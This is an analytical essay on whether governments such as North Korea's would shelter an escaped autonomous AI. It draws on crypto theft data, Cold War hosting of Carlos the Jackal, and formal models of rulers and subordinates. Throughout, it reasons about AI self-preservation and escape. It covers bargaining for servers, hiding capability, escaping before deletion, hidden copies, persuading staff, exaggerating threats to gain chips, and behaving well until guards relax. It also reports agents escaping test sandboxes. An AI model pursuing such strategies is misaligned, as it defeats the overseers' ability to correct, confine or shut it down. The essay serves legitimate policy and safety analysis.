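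On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the next day, TRM Labs raised its estimate of North Korean thefts to $7.4 billion for 2026 and $12.8 billion since 2017. TRM Labs sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, and its count depends on its own attributions. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft, but President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026).

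North Korea can't spend all of this money. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reported that by November 12, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance funds. TRM Labs calculated that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. Two weeks later, the thieves were moving closer to cashing out some of those assets through little-known exchange services, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

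IT work brings in less. US officials estimated that it earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers*. The monitoring team, however, estimates that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, so even 1,500 workers at the top of that range would earn only $180 million a year. Both estimates can be right only if several thousand more people work elsewhere, including in North Korea, or if the top earners make far more than is typical.

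North Korea can already steal billions with human hackers, so it needs an AI's help less than a regime that can't. But it also knows what a better hacker is worth, and its hackers could test the AI's claims and use its discoveries within days.

### American models at work for Pyongyang

North Korean operatives already use commercial AI. Google reported in January 2025 that North Korean government hackers had used its Gemini model to research targets, write scripts and draft cover letters. OpenAI said the following month that it had banned accounts apparently connected with the fake-worker scheme. In August 2025 Anthropic described workers who used its model Claude to pass coding tests and then to do their jobs at large American technology companies. Many of them seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Anthropic concluded that workers no longer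 needed years of specialised training, a requirement that had limited the size of the scheme.

Reports from 2026 describe similar uses. Google said in February that a North Korean group had used Gemini to collect public information about people the group wanted to deceive. The US Treasury said when announcing its October sanctions that the IT-worker networks had used AI tools to generate and transfer money (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses*, 2026). AI companies can report only the accounts they catch, so actual use is probably wider.

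These operatives type their work into systems run by American companies, which can read it and pass it to the FBI. Fear of American surveillance evidently doesn't stop them when the AI is useful enough. But they risk only a single operation or a false identity, and the most the company can do to North Korea is close the account. Hosting an uncontrolled AI would be a much greater risk to the regime.

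North Korea also has less need to host an AI because its workers can use commercial models. A worker who needs help with English or routine programming can open another account under another name. An escaped AI would have to offer something the companies refuse to sell, such as unrestricted help with hacking.

### Engineers, chips and electricity

North Korea has competent AI researchers but no publicly known model near the international frontier. Hyuk Kim, who studied the country's scientific publications for 38 North in January 2024, found research on machine learning for pandemic control, nuclear reactor safety and simulated battles, some of it with Chinese co-authors. In March 2025, state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of AI-equipped attack drones and reported that he wanted unmanned weapons and AI to have top priority. These efforts suggest that North Korea has people who could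 install and maintain an AI system, though they would probably find it harder to tell whether a much more advanced system was deceiving them.

The main obstacle is getting chips. Since December 2017 a UN resolution has barred countries from selling industrial machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips far more widely. But the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. North Korean front companies already buy military and commercial technology through networks abroad, so they might obtain some of those chips if they paid enough.

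Suppose North Korea wanted 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fill 1,250 standard servers. They could run many AI agents, but would be far too few to train a rival to the best American models. At roughly $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, they would cost $500 million, about a fifth of what the Binance thieves still held in assets that nobody could freeze. The servers would weigh around 160 tonnes, which a few lorries could carry. The regime could probably find the money and the transport, but it would struggle to buy so many servers without alerting the sellers or American intelligence, and it would need spare parts afterwards.

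Despite its power shortages, North Korea generates enough electricity to run thousands of AI chips. South Korea's statistics agency estimated the North's output at about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023, around a twentieth of the South's. Running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 14 megawatts, including cooling, or half a per cent of that output over a year. Frequent power cuts would interrupt the work, but the regime keeps its weapons factories running and could give a data centre the same priority. A cluster of 200,000 chips would need about a tenth of the country's electricity, which the leadership would have to take from industries it also values.

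So North Korea might support an AI that wanted protection and a modest number of machines, but it would be a poor choice for one that wanted to grow quickly.

### Computers in another country

North Korea could avoid the shortage of chips by renting computers abroad. Its operatives already use Chinese internet connections, false identities and foreign cloud services. If a North Korean front company rented servers for an uncontrolled AI, North Korea would still be the AI's host.

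North Korea could not defend servers it rented. In November 2026 the United States disrupted cloud infrastructure that North Korean hackers had used in FaceStealer, a scheme that had taken about $400 million over 18 months, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* (2026). A cloud company can close an account in minutes, and the police can seize a server. An AI that could rent servers itself by posing as an ordinary customer would therefore gain little from having North Korea rent them.

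China might offer better protection, since it has tolerated more than a thousand North Korean IT workers despite the UN resolution. In 2024, members of the monitoring team gave Beijing much of their information about these networks, but the activity continued. But these workers defraud foreign companies, so tolerating them does China little harm. An AI that nobody could command would endanger Chinese networks first, and Beijing could cut off its electricity without asking Pyongyang. If Beijing knew about the AI and let it stay, China would be a host as well.

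Renting a data centre abroad would give North Korea plenty of chips, which are scarce at home, but it would also give up whatever safety isolation provides. The regime has few network connections to watch on its own territory, whereas the data centre would be well connected and outside its control.

### How much could isolation confine?

Few other governments have the regime's advantages in containing an AI at home. It could keep the machines in a guarded building with no connection to Kwangmyong, the national intranet, or to the outside world. If it did connect them, their traffic would leave through one provider and a few routes. The state could monitor or cut these without the disruption to banks, airlines and hospitals that a shutdown causes in Russia. It also controls where its engineers live and travel. Officials in Pyongyang might therefore think the danger more manageable than officials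 in Moscow would.

But the AI would be most useful to the people who are already exempt from the country's isolation. If a hacking unit asked it for ways into an exchange abroad, operatives in China would run the AI's code on computers around the world. They might not understand all of the code, and some of it could serve the AI's purposes instead of theirs. Cutting the cable in Pyongyang would not stop code that was already running abroad.

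### What Kim allows his own services

The ban on the global internet mainly keeps foreign news and ideas from ordinary North Koreans. An AI in a locked intelligence facility would not expose them to either, so the ban is weak evidence that Kim would refuse one. The monitoring team describes North Korea as an "aggressive and highly risk-acceptant" user of cyber power, which fits the advantage view better.

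North Korea's hackers also work with criminal gangs that Pyongyang doesn't control. Since at least February 2025, a North Korean group called Moonstone Sleet has leased ransomware from Qilin, a gang based in Russia. Another group, Andariel, probably works with the gang behind the Play ransomware. But Pyongyang needs little from either gang beyond software, which it can stop using at any time.

The exception for hackers and IT workers has conditions that an uncontrolled AI couldn't meet. The regime chooses these people, takes most of their earnings, supervises them and can punish their families if they defect. Its willingness to let them online is good evidence that it will relax a strict rule for money and intelligence, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for an agent it couldn't punish.

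A hacking unit might also make the initial decision without Kim. Andariel carries out ransomware attacks to pay its own operating costs, including rented computer infrastructure, so a unit like it could probably give an AI a few foreign servers without asking for money. One of the monitoring governments thinks Kim probably has a direct line to the hacking units for important operations, but he may not hear about every server they rent. For a data centre with thousands of smuggled chips, though, the unit would need money, electricity and guards from other parts of the state, so somebody would have to ask him.

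## Could a regime host an autonomous AI under guard?

A government that distrusts an escaped AI but doesn't want a rival to have it could host it under guard, keeping it confined and collecting whatever it produces. North Korea's isolation would help, but any state with enough chips and a few loyal engineers could try.

In Shulman's bargain, the AI asks for server farms that it will control, but a cautious regime would want to keep control of any machines it offered. If the guard were perfect, the regime could at least switch the AI off, so the AI would no longer be uncontrolled. The AI would also get very little from the deal beyond survival. Any agreement would have to fall somewhere between full control by the AI and full control by the regime.

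### What each concession buys

| What the regime allows | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed machine, with staff carrying questions in and answers out | Designs, analysis of stolen files, software flaws that engineers can check | Misleading answers, or code that does more than it appears to |
| More chips | Harder problems solved, many tasks at once | More copies running, and more output than the guards can review |
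| A network connection | Live cyber operations, current intelligence | Copies abroad that the regime can't delete |
| Permanent staff who know the system well | Quick repairs, better questions, faster use of the results | People the AI can persuade, and whose careers depend on its success |

The benefit and the danger grow together because they come from the same abilities. An agent that can use a connection to break into a foreign ministry's network might also use it to escape. The regime can ease this trade-off a little. Some hardware lets data into a building but not out, so the AI could read foreign traffic without being able to reply. But human operators would then have to carry out its attacks, which would be slower.

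A regime may also find it hard to stop at the first concession. Once the sealed machine has produced something valuable, the officials in charge will know roughly what it could do with twice as many chips, but they will still be guessing how much danger the extra chips would add.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Neither side can bind itself to keep the deal. The regime could promise never to delete the AI, but no court would enforce that promise, and the next leader might not feel bound by it. The regime could also copy the weights as soon as it had them and experiment on the copies. If the AI promised to stay in its building, the regime would have no way to hold it to that once the AI was able to leave.

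Each side could protect itself only by removing the other's protection. For example, a copy in another country would protect the AI if the host broke its word, but the host could then no longer use threats to control the AI.

The political scientist James Fearon explained some wars in a similar way in 1995. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's bargain once it is strong, so its rival may attack while it still can. An AI that gains chips and connections is also growing stronger, so its host has a reason to shut it down early. If the AI understands this, it has a reason to escape early or to hide how strong it has become.

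Suppose the AI values freedom on its own machines at 100 and each year under guard at 10, and the host will delete it if it tries to escape and fails. If it expects five more years of shelter, staying is worth 50, so an escape is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it expects the host to delete it after one more year, staying is worth 10, and a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. A host known for breaking its word therefore makes its guest more dangerous. Better treatment helps only up to a point, because extra chips make staying more attractive but also make escape more likely to succeed. (The example assumes an AI with stable aims that plans years ahead, which may not describe a real one.)

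### Why the Soviet bloc let Carlos in

Secret services have sheltered dangerous people they could not command. Carlos the Jackal, a Venezuelan named Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, led the raid on the oil ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 1975, which killed three people. He then fell out with his Palestinian commanders and formed his own small group, and from 1978 he rested and held meetings in Prague, Budapest and East Berlin.

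Carlos the Jackal came to Prague uninvited, under false names and usually with a diplomatic passport from a friendly Arab state. *The Anxious Host*, Richterova's study of about 5,000 newly released documents, found that the Czechoslovak security service, the StB, considered him a threat from his first known visit. She calls Czechoslovakia an "anxious host", meaning a state that is strong enough to expel a terrorist but tolerates him because he seems to be an ideological ally or because it fears revenge.

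In Budapest, Carlos proposed a bargain much like the one Shulman imagined. *The system and forms of cooperation between the Hungarian and East German state security services* (Beke, 2023) reports that he offered to carry out operations abroad for Hungary in return for money and security. Hungary's leaders refused to meet him but let him stay. *Chasing Out Carlos The Jackal* (Farkas and LeBor, 2025) gives several reasons: Hungary followed Moscow's line, it wanted to oblige his patrons in Syria and Libya, and he was unlikely to attack Hungarian targets while he lived in Budapest.

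According to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Meeting between Czechoslovak and Hungarian Interior Ministry Officials* (1981), Romania gave Carlos's group weapons, explosives, passports and training, and Carlos attacked Romanian exiles in return. Hungary, meanwhile, housed the group and bore much of the risk. A state could likewise use an AI running in a neighbour's data centre.

### Watched but not commanded

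Hungary watched Carlos closely. The owner of the house he rented in Budapest was secretly working with state security, which recorded what the occupants said and searched the rooms when they were out. Colonel József Varga met Carlos about 25 times. The group remained armed despite the surveillance. An interior ministry inventory from October 1980, described in JTA's *Hungary Was Haven for Terrorists Interior Minister Tells Parliament*, listed more than 100 pounds of explosives and 5,000 rounds of ammunition.

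By September 1980 the Hungarians also knew that Romania had hired Carlos to bomb Radio Free Europe, the American-funded station in Munich. The bomb exploded on February 21, 1981, and severely injured several employees. The next day the group gathered in Budapest. Beke writes that the Hungarians did not know exactly when the attack would happen, but he found no document showing that they had warned a Western service. They may not have wanted to stop it, but either way, knowing the plan did not give them command of the people carrying it out.

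Carlos could respond to pressure from his hosts with violence. In August 1979 Hungarian agents openly chased his taxi through Budapest to frighten him into leaving. According to Farkas and LeBor, he got out and shot at their cars, missing the agents by luck. He stayed in Hungary after the incident.

In April 1981 Varga told his Czechoslovak colleagues that Hungary would need two weeks to resolve the problem. It planned to tell Carlos that he was unwelcome, but still allow short visits out of regard for Libya and Syria. Carlos kept returning for more than four years. Hungary finally expelled him on September 15, 1985, according to Farkas and LeBor, though Beke dates his final departure to 1986. An American diplomat had twice raised the subject with Hungary's ambassador that summer and hinted that the story might leak. Hungary had joined the International Monetary Fund in 1982 and needed good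 relations with the West, so hosting Carlos had become riskier.

Czechoslovakia tried to keep him out. The StB put his known aliases on a list of undesirable persons in May 1979, but in August he entered on a South Yemeni diplomatic passport. When he returned in June 1986, the StB learned of it a day late and took another day to start following him. An officer then went to his hotel room and told him that French agents had come to kill him and that the state could not guarantee his safety. He left within hours. Richterova explained in Radio Prague International's *Days of the Jackal* that the StB had invented the French agents because it was afraid to tell him openly to leave. While he was leaving, the interior ministry had its new anti-terrorist unit guard the American embassy.

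In *From Prague With a Shove* (Young, 2025), Richterova discussed her book *Watching the Jackals* and concluded that "access is not the same as control". The StB could meet its violent guests, watch them and sometimes steer them, but it could not use them to project power. Hosting them gave it some short-term knowledge but caused lasting diplomatic and legal trouble.

Still, the arrangement went better than the hosts had feared. Carlos said he would not attack socialist countries, and a large StB investigation in 1979 found no proof that he was planning to. Richterova records no revenge on Czechoslovakia after he left. He had a strong reason to behave because he was running out of places to go. An AI with few other possible hosts might behave for the same reason, at least until it found another host.

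The StB could get rid of Carlos by putting him on a plane because he could be in only one place. An AI could appear to leave while a copy stayed behind on a forgotten server. But a state that was sure it had every copy could delete them all without a trial or a quarrel with a country like Syria.

### Guests as prisoners

Iran kept tighter control over the dangerous people it hosted. After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, al-Qaeda commanders and some of Osama bin Laden's relatives fled to Iran. From about 2003, Iran detained many of them, often in guarded compounds with their families, and did not hand them to the United States. The detainees gave Tehran something to trade and some protection against an al-Qaeda attack.

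Al-Qaeda members outside Iran could also bargain for those held there. In 2015 Iran reportedly released several senior figures from detention, including Saif al-Adel, in exchange for an Iranian diplomat kidnapped in Yemen. Holding al-Qaeda members also brought violence by the group's enemies to Tehran. In August 2020 gunmen reportedly working for Israel killed the al-Qaeda commander Abu Muhammad al-Masri there.

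Iran's method depends on someone outside wanting the prisoners back safely. If Shulman is right that an AI may care little about losing any single copy, a government could not use a captured copy as a hostage, and the other copies could act without regard for it.

### From watching people to watching software

In some ways software is easier to watch than a terrorist. Unlike the StB with Carlos, a state with sole possession of an AI could record every word it produced, pause it, return it to an earlier point, and test how the same copy responded to a hundred different temptations.

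But somebody has to understand the recordings. The only surviving transcript of a bugged meeting of the Carlos group in Prague is fragmentary, partly because the StB was short of Arabic speakers. It had to send the tape to Moscow. Richterova writes that the service had spent decades perfecting its control of the "internal enemy" and was poorly prepared to deal with foreigners. It misspelled names, mixed up nationalities, and thought the group had 80 to 100 members, when the core was four or five people. In Radio Prague International's *Watching the Jackals*, she says the StB was "less in charge" of its foreign guests than Czechs had been taught to believe.

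A ministry guarding an AI would have a similar shortage. It would need people who can tell a harmless program from one with a hidden purpose, and even the leading developers cannot fully explain why their models act as they do. The ministry could ask a second AI to read the output, but then it would have to trust the second AI. A ruler who picks guards for their loyalty, as the theories of dictators and their viziers predict, may end up with guards who can't do this work.

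A police state's existing skills would be more useful for watching the people around the AI than for monitoring the AI itself. Such a state knows how to vet engineers, follow them home, search their bags and keep each of them ignorant of what the others are doing. An AI trying to talk a technician into carrying out a disk would probably have a harder time in Pyongyang than in California. But engineers who are forbidden to discuss their work with each other are also less likely to notice that something is wrong.

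Specialists have had trouble confining AI too. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot escaped from test environments, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, escaped while the American company Frontier Security was testing it with software from the UK AI Security Institute (The Next Web, 2026). Preliminary tests by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI had placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). These environments were set up for testing, and a secret service might take more care, but it would have to confine its AI for years.

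### When the guards are too confident

A regime's decision will depend on how good it thinks its guard is, which may have little to do with how good the guard actually is. The StB closed its file on Carlos in March 1983, assuming that his group was gone. His associates kept coming, and three years later he checked into his usual hotel. Varga's two weeks are another example.

Years without trouble would make such mistakes worse. Suppose an official starts out thinking the guard is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and assumes that an unsound guard would fail in half of all years. After five years without an incident, he will be 97 per cent sure that the guard is sound. But an AI waiting for a better moment would also behave well in the meantime. If an unsound guard would fail visibly in only one year out of twenty, the same five years should raise his confidence from 50 per cent to just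 56. The more patient the AI is, the less he can learn from its good behaviour, and an official who has reported five good years to his superiors has little reason to point this out.

A regime's obsession with control could make it more willing to host an AI. A government that has controlled the internet and kept its generals obedient for decades may think a computer in a locked building would be easy to guard, while one that knows it is bad at guarding things may refuse.

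The AI's freedom to choose whom it approaches adds to the problem. If five governments each had a one-in-ten chance of overrating their guard badly enough to accept, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 41 per cent. Any government that accepted would probably be one of those most mistaken about its own abilities.

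## When would short-term advantage outweigh the fear?

A ruler who knows his guard might fail may still host the AI if he is likely to lose power without it. The advantage view depends on this possibility, and a short calculation shows how much risk it could justify.

### A calculation about survival

Let s0 be the regime's chance of surviving the next few years without the AI, and s1 its chance with an AI that cooperates throughout. Let q be the chance that the AI turns on its host, and assume that no regime survives this. A regime that hosts the AI has to avoid betrayal and also get through its other troubles, so its chance of survival is (1 − q) × s1. Hosting is the better choice if this is greater than s0, which means

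q < 1 − s0/s1

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates for any country.

| Regime | Survival without the AI (s0) | Survival with a cooperative AI (s1) | Highest acceptable risk of betrayal (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3% |
| Embattled, and the AI helps a great deal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Embattled, but the AI helps only a little | 0.40 | 0.45 | 11% |

A secure ruler should refuse unless he is almost certain that the AI will behave. An embattled ruler could rationally accept even odds that it will, but only if an AI that behaved would double his chances of keeping power. Desperation alone isn't enough, because a regime whose soldiers have stopped fighting may gain little from better hacking.

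The same calculation can support the reluctance view. A ruler who puts the risk of betrayal at 60 per cent should refuse in all three cases, so the difference between the two views is partly about how dangerous rulers believe such an AI to be. The risk and the benefit also tend to grow together, and the ruler would learn about the benefit much sooner.

In Zakharov's model, rulers who care less about the future take bigger risks with able subordinates. Such a ruler would also take bigger risks with an autonomous AI. An AI that planned to betray him would probably wait until it had more chips, so most of the danger might come after the period he cares about. His younger officials, who hope to hold office for decades, would have good reason to object to hosting it.

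The calculation covers only survival, but rulers want other things too. Xi Jinping has removed dozens of senior officers since mid-2023. In *The Danger in the Middle*, Wuthnow (2026) points out that the removals could make Xi less confident in his army, but his increased power could also leave him freer to order an attack on Taiwan. An AI that made up for the missing commanders might tempt him even if his position were safe.

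### What happens to a fallen ruler

A ruler who can retire abroad has less reason to gamble than one who expects to die if he loses power. Suppose the embattled ruler values staying in power at 1, a comfortable exile at 0.5 and death at 0. An ordinary defeat would send him into exile, but the AI's betrayal would kill him. Refusing is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. Hosting a cooperative AI is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. He should therefore accept at most a 22 per cent risk of betrayal, compared with 50 per cent if defeat also meant death.

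Debs and Goemans apply a similar idea to war in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. In their model, a leader concedes more for peace if the outcome of the dispute has little effect on his time in office, and if losing office would do him little other harm. Foreign governments could therefore make an AI's offer less attractive to a dictator who is losing a war by promising him safe exile, provided he believed them.

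### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists call a desperate leader's risky bet "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) develops the idea in a formal model of foreign intervention, in which a head of state knows much more than the people he is supposed to serve. Because the leader's punishment is limited, if he is about to lose power anyway, he has little time in office left to lose from a failed war, so even a small chance of victory may make fighting worthwhile.

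Goemans applied this to the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000). He argues that democracies and dictatorships both tend to leave losing wars, democracies to satisfy the public and dictatorships because their rulers fear being overthrown by enemies at home. In his view, the rulers of mixed regimes, which exclude much of the population from power but contain several competing groups, see little extra risk in fighting on. Imperial Germany, one of his cases, had an elected parliament that could not choose the government.

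Germany also made a bargain that resembles hosting. In April 1917 it let Lenin, who wanted a revolution in Germany too, cross its territory by train from Switzerland to Russia. The conservative monarchy helped a man it could not command because he could hurt Russia, a more immediate enemy. Lenin took power in November and signed a peace treaty with Germany the following March. By the autumn of 1918 the Soviet embassy in Berlin was giving money to German revolutionaries. The Kaiser abdicated that November, mainly because Germany had lost in the west. Lenin only passed through Germany, so it took a smaller risk than a host would.

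If Goemans is right, a full dictatorship like North Korea might gamble less readily than imperial Germany did. The broadest test of the theory is even less favourable to it. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans examined 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992. Because a leader's weakness might lead him into a crisis and a crisis might weaken him, they estimated both effects together. A higher risk of losing office made leaders less likely to start an international crisis, and a higher risk of a crisis made them more likely to lose office.

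Secure leaders may start more crises because they can survive a failure. By the same reasoning, a weak dictator might turn the AI away because another failure could bring him down. But the comparison with hosting an AI is loose. Starting a crisis means confronting an enemy in public, whereas a ruler could take in an AI secretly and get help before the danger appeared. The study also estimates a general tendency across all leaders, including elected ones who expected to live comfortably after leaving office. The theory best fits dictators who are almost certain to fall, and they are rare.

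Responsibility for the war may also matter. *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders whom the public can link to the decision to fight are more likely to be punished at home if they don't win, and so conduct wars differently from leaders who inherited them. Prorok (2013) similarly argues that leaders who bear the blame for a civil war have a reason to prolong a losing fight. On this account, Putin would be more open to an AI's offer than a successor who could blame the invasion of Ukraine on him. A ruler who had approved hosting an AI would also be responsible for that decision, so he might keep the system running after the first signs of trouble.

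### Palace plots and foreign armies

The survival calculation conflicts with the vizier model, in which a ruler who is likely to be vulnerable picks a loyal but mediocre servant. They may conflict because rulers need different kinds of servants for foreign threats than for domestic ones, as the cases of Stalin and Hitler suggested.

Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, studied more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found signs that leaders favour generals with personal ties when threatened at home and experienced ones when threatened from abroad. The share of generals on the Party's Central Committee with career ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 per cent around the splits and protests of 1987 and 1989 and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. The share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent when tension with the United States over Taiwan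 grew in the late 1990s.

The evidence for this pattern is better for foreign threats than for domestic ones. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from Mattingly's data, but the domestic results changed substantially and sometimes reversed when they defined years of domestic threat differently. The foreign results kept their direction more often, though their size and statistical strength also varied. Mattingly's theory makes no prediction for a ruler who faces both threats together, as a dictator losing a war often does.

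McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the vizier model because it treats competence as skill at judging how dangerous an enemy is, rather than skill at defeating him. If a poor general makes defeat more likely, a weak ruler can hardly risk appointing one. They argue that a ruler does better to appoint a competent general and give him fewer resources. The equivalent for an AI would be to host a very capable system on few chips.

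Their own model also gives a reason why a serious enemy can make a servant more loyal. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to beat the foreign enemy before he can enjoy power. Let P be his chance of beating the enemy, k the chance that his coup succeeds, b the value of his present position (with ruling worth 1), and c the cost of attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth P × b and a coup is worth P × k − c, so a coup pays only if

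P × (k − b) > c

Suppose k is 0.7, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. A general who expects to beat the enemy nine times in ten gains from a coup, because 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4) is 0.27, which is greater than c. If he expects to win only one time in four, the result falls to 0.075, which is less than c, and he stays loyal. An AI might make the same calculation if its host's enemy intended to delete it.

This loyalty is less reliable when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat will give the general more than the war requires, and perhaps enough for a coup. An AI that read the enemy's messages could exaggerate the danger to get more chips.

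Subordinates can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have less reason to fight for the old one. An AI would likewise have less reason to defend its host if the new rulers were likely to keep it running.

The source of the threat matters partly because it determines who would take over the data centre. Plotters within the regime would gain the machines and the engineers along with the government, so they could credibly offer to keep the AI running. The AI would have a strong reason to help its host against an invading army that might destroy it, but if the invader wanted the AI for itself, the AI could change sides.

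An AI that might be good at finding disloyal officers is also more valuable to a dictator who feels threatened by insiders. He could therefore want one out of the same fear that led him to dismiss his best general. Mattingly's distinction fits generals better than it would fit such an AI.

Foreign armies also topple autocratic regimes less often than domestic opponents do. Mattingly cites figures from Barbara Geddes and colleagues showing that, between 1946 and 2010, coups caused 35 per cent of the collapses of such regimes, mass revolts caused 25 per cent, and foreign powers imposed less than 5 per cent. A lost war can still lead to a coup or a revolt, but most dictators have more to fear from domestic opponents, who could take over the AI, than from foreign armies, which would delete it.

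### If a rival might accept

A secure ruler may become less secure when another government hosts the AI. Suppose two rivals receive the same offer. If both refuse, each has the secure regime's 0.95 chance of survival. If only one hosts, its chance rises to 0.98 and its rival's falls to 0.80. If both host, each has a 0.92 chance. Each should therefore accept a risk from the AI of up to 3 per cent if its rival refuses, but up to 13 per cent if its rival accepts.

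If both governments think the risk is 8 per cent, each will refuse to host the AI as long as it is confident that the other has refused. Without that confidence, both may accept a bargain that leaves them worse off, since each would have about a 0.85 chance of survival (0.92 × 0.92) instead of 0.95. A treaty against hosting could help them, but only if they could find secret data centres. If they thought the risk was 2 per cent, each would want to host the AI regardless of what the other did, and a treaty would be much harder to keep.

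The AI could warn both governments, as in Shulman's account, that somebody else will take the deal. The warning might be true in both cases, because the AI could send a copy of itself to each. The two hosts would then have little advantage over each other, and if the copies had the same aims, they might cooperate against both governments.

A government that believes a rival is hosting an autonomous AI can expose the arrangement, threaten sanctions or sabotage the data centre instead of hosting one itself. The United States and China have more of these options than a weak state, so fear of a rival's AI gives them less reason to accept one. A weak state that could neither stop its neighbour nor defend itself would have more reason to accept.

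### Personalist, party and military regimes

A personalist ruler is probably the most likely to accept in an emergency. He can decide alone and in secret, and he often has no safe way out of office. Saddam Hussein was hanged, and rebels captured and killed Muammar Gaddafi. But under the vizier model, he is also the ruler who would most fear a brilliant adviser and get the worst advice about one.

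A ruling party has more reason to care about the distant future, because it hopes to outlast its current leader. Its senior members may keep their positions after he falls, so a gamble that suits him may not suit them, and they can object if he has to consult them. The Chinese and Soviet parties placed political officers in the army to keep its commanders loyal. A party that hosted an AI could place such officers among the engineers but not inside the system. China looked more like a party-led regime of this kind twenty years ago than it does now. Only Xi and one other man are left on the Central Military Commission, so fewer people can stop him.

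Military rulers differ in how much they have to lose. Brazil's generals returned power to civilians in 1985 under the protection of an amnesty, while an Argentine court convicted former junta leaders the same year. Officers who can return to their barracks have less reason to gamble. But Argentina's junta gambled when it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during an economic crisis. General Leopoldo Galtieri lost the presidency within days of Argentina's surrender in June. Military rulers might be better than a personalist dictator's courtiers at judging an AI's value in battle, but they might also object to a machine that could replace them.

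The regimes that would gain most from an AI may have the least to offer it. Myanmar's generals seized power in 2021 and then lost much of the country to armed opponents. They might accept a large risk, but they have few advanced chips. China has far more chips and a more secure government. An escaped AI looking for a powerful host would therefore have to persuade a regime that didn't urgently need its help.

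### Democracies under the same pressure

An elected leader usually loses much less by leaving office. If the embattled ruler in the earlier example valued life after an ordinary defeat at 0.9 instead of 0.5, he should accept a risk of at most 4 per cent. Chiozza and Goemans also suggest that democracies start fewer crises because their leaders are less secure. An elected leader would also find it harder to arrange a secret bargain, since the courts, opposition parties and press that Harari describes might discover it.

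Defeat would be much worse for a democracy's leader if an invasion threatened the country's existence. On the day Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Winston Churchill offered help to Stalin, although he had wanted to crush the Bolsheviks after the First World War. Britain and its allies defeated Germany, but within a few years communist governments ruled most of eastern Europe. Churchill knew he could not control Stalin, though he was allying with him rather than sheltering him.

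Democracies also arm groups they cannot fully command. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* treats foreign support for rebels as a case of delegation, in which a state avoids fighting an enemy directly but gives up some control of its foreign policy. The state may also choose rebels without knowing enough about how competent or reliable they are. In the 1980s the United States paid for weapons for Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army, and some of their commanders later fought American troops. That risk seemed acceptable to American officials partly because Afghanistan was far away, but a government hosting an AI it could not control would face the risk on its own territory.

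### Regime type or insecurity?

Regime type may explain little of a country's reluctance to host the AI once we account for how insecure its leader is and how far it lags in technology. The remaining differences mostly make an autocrat more likely to accept, because he tends to lose more when he falls from power, needs fewer people's consent and can keep the deal secret more easily. His habit of control would make him less likely to accept if it led him to rate the risk of betrayal higher than an elected leader would. We don't know whether it does, because the same habit can make him overconfident about guarding the AI.

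These explanations are hard to separate using existing cases. Russia is authoritarian, at war and behind in AI, so any one of these facts could explain an unusual decision by its government. China's government loosened its rules for AI companies when it felt behind, but the country's economy was also weak then, and its form of government hardly changed.

Comparisons between countries under similar pressure would be more useful. Ukraine and Russia are both fighting a long war and developing autonomous drones, but Ukraine has the more competitive political system. If Ukraine were just as willing to use systems that its commanders could not recall, that would suggest war matters more than the type of regime. The comparison would be imperfect, because Ukraine is fighting for its existence and Russia is not. Countries at peace could help measure the effect of lagging behind. Democracies without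 leading AI companies could show whether Russia's interest in outside help is unusual.

Studying changes within one country would avoid some of these problems. If China allowed its army's AI more freedom after a military scare and restricted it after a purge, while its political system stayed the same, the source of the threat would be a likely explanation for the shift. Researchers could look for such shifts in procurement requests and military regulations, though the most important decisions would probably be secret.

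The most direct evidence would be how a government responded after finding that one of its own models resisted shutdown. If a secure government kept such a model running, that would weaken the reluctance view. If an embattled dictatorship deleted a useful one, that would weaken the advantage view. To interpret either decision, we would need to know what the officials thought the model could do, since a ruler who believes he can still switch it off hasn't knowingly accepted an AI he cannot control.
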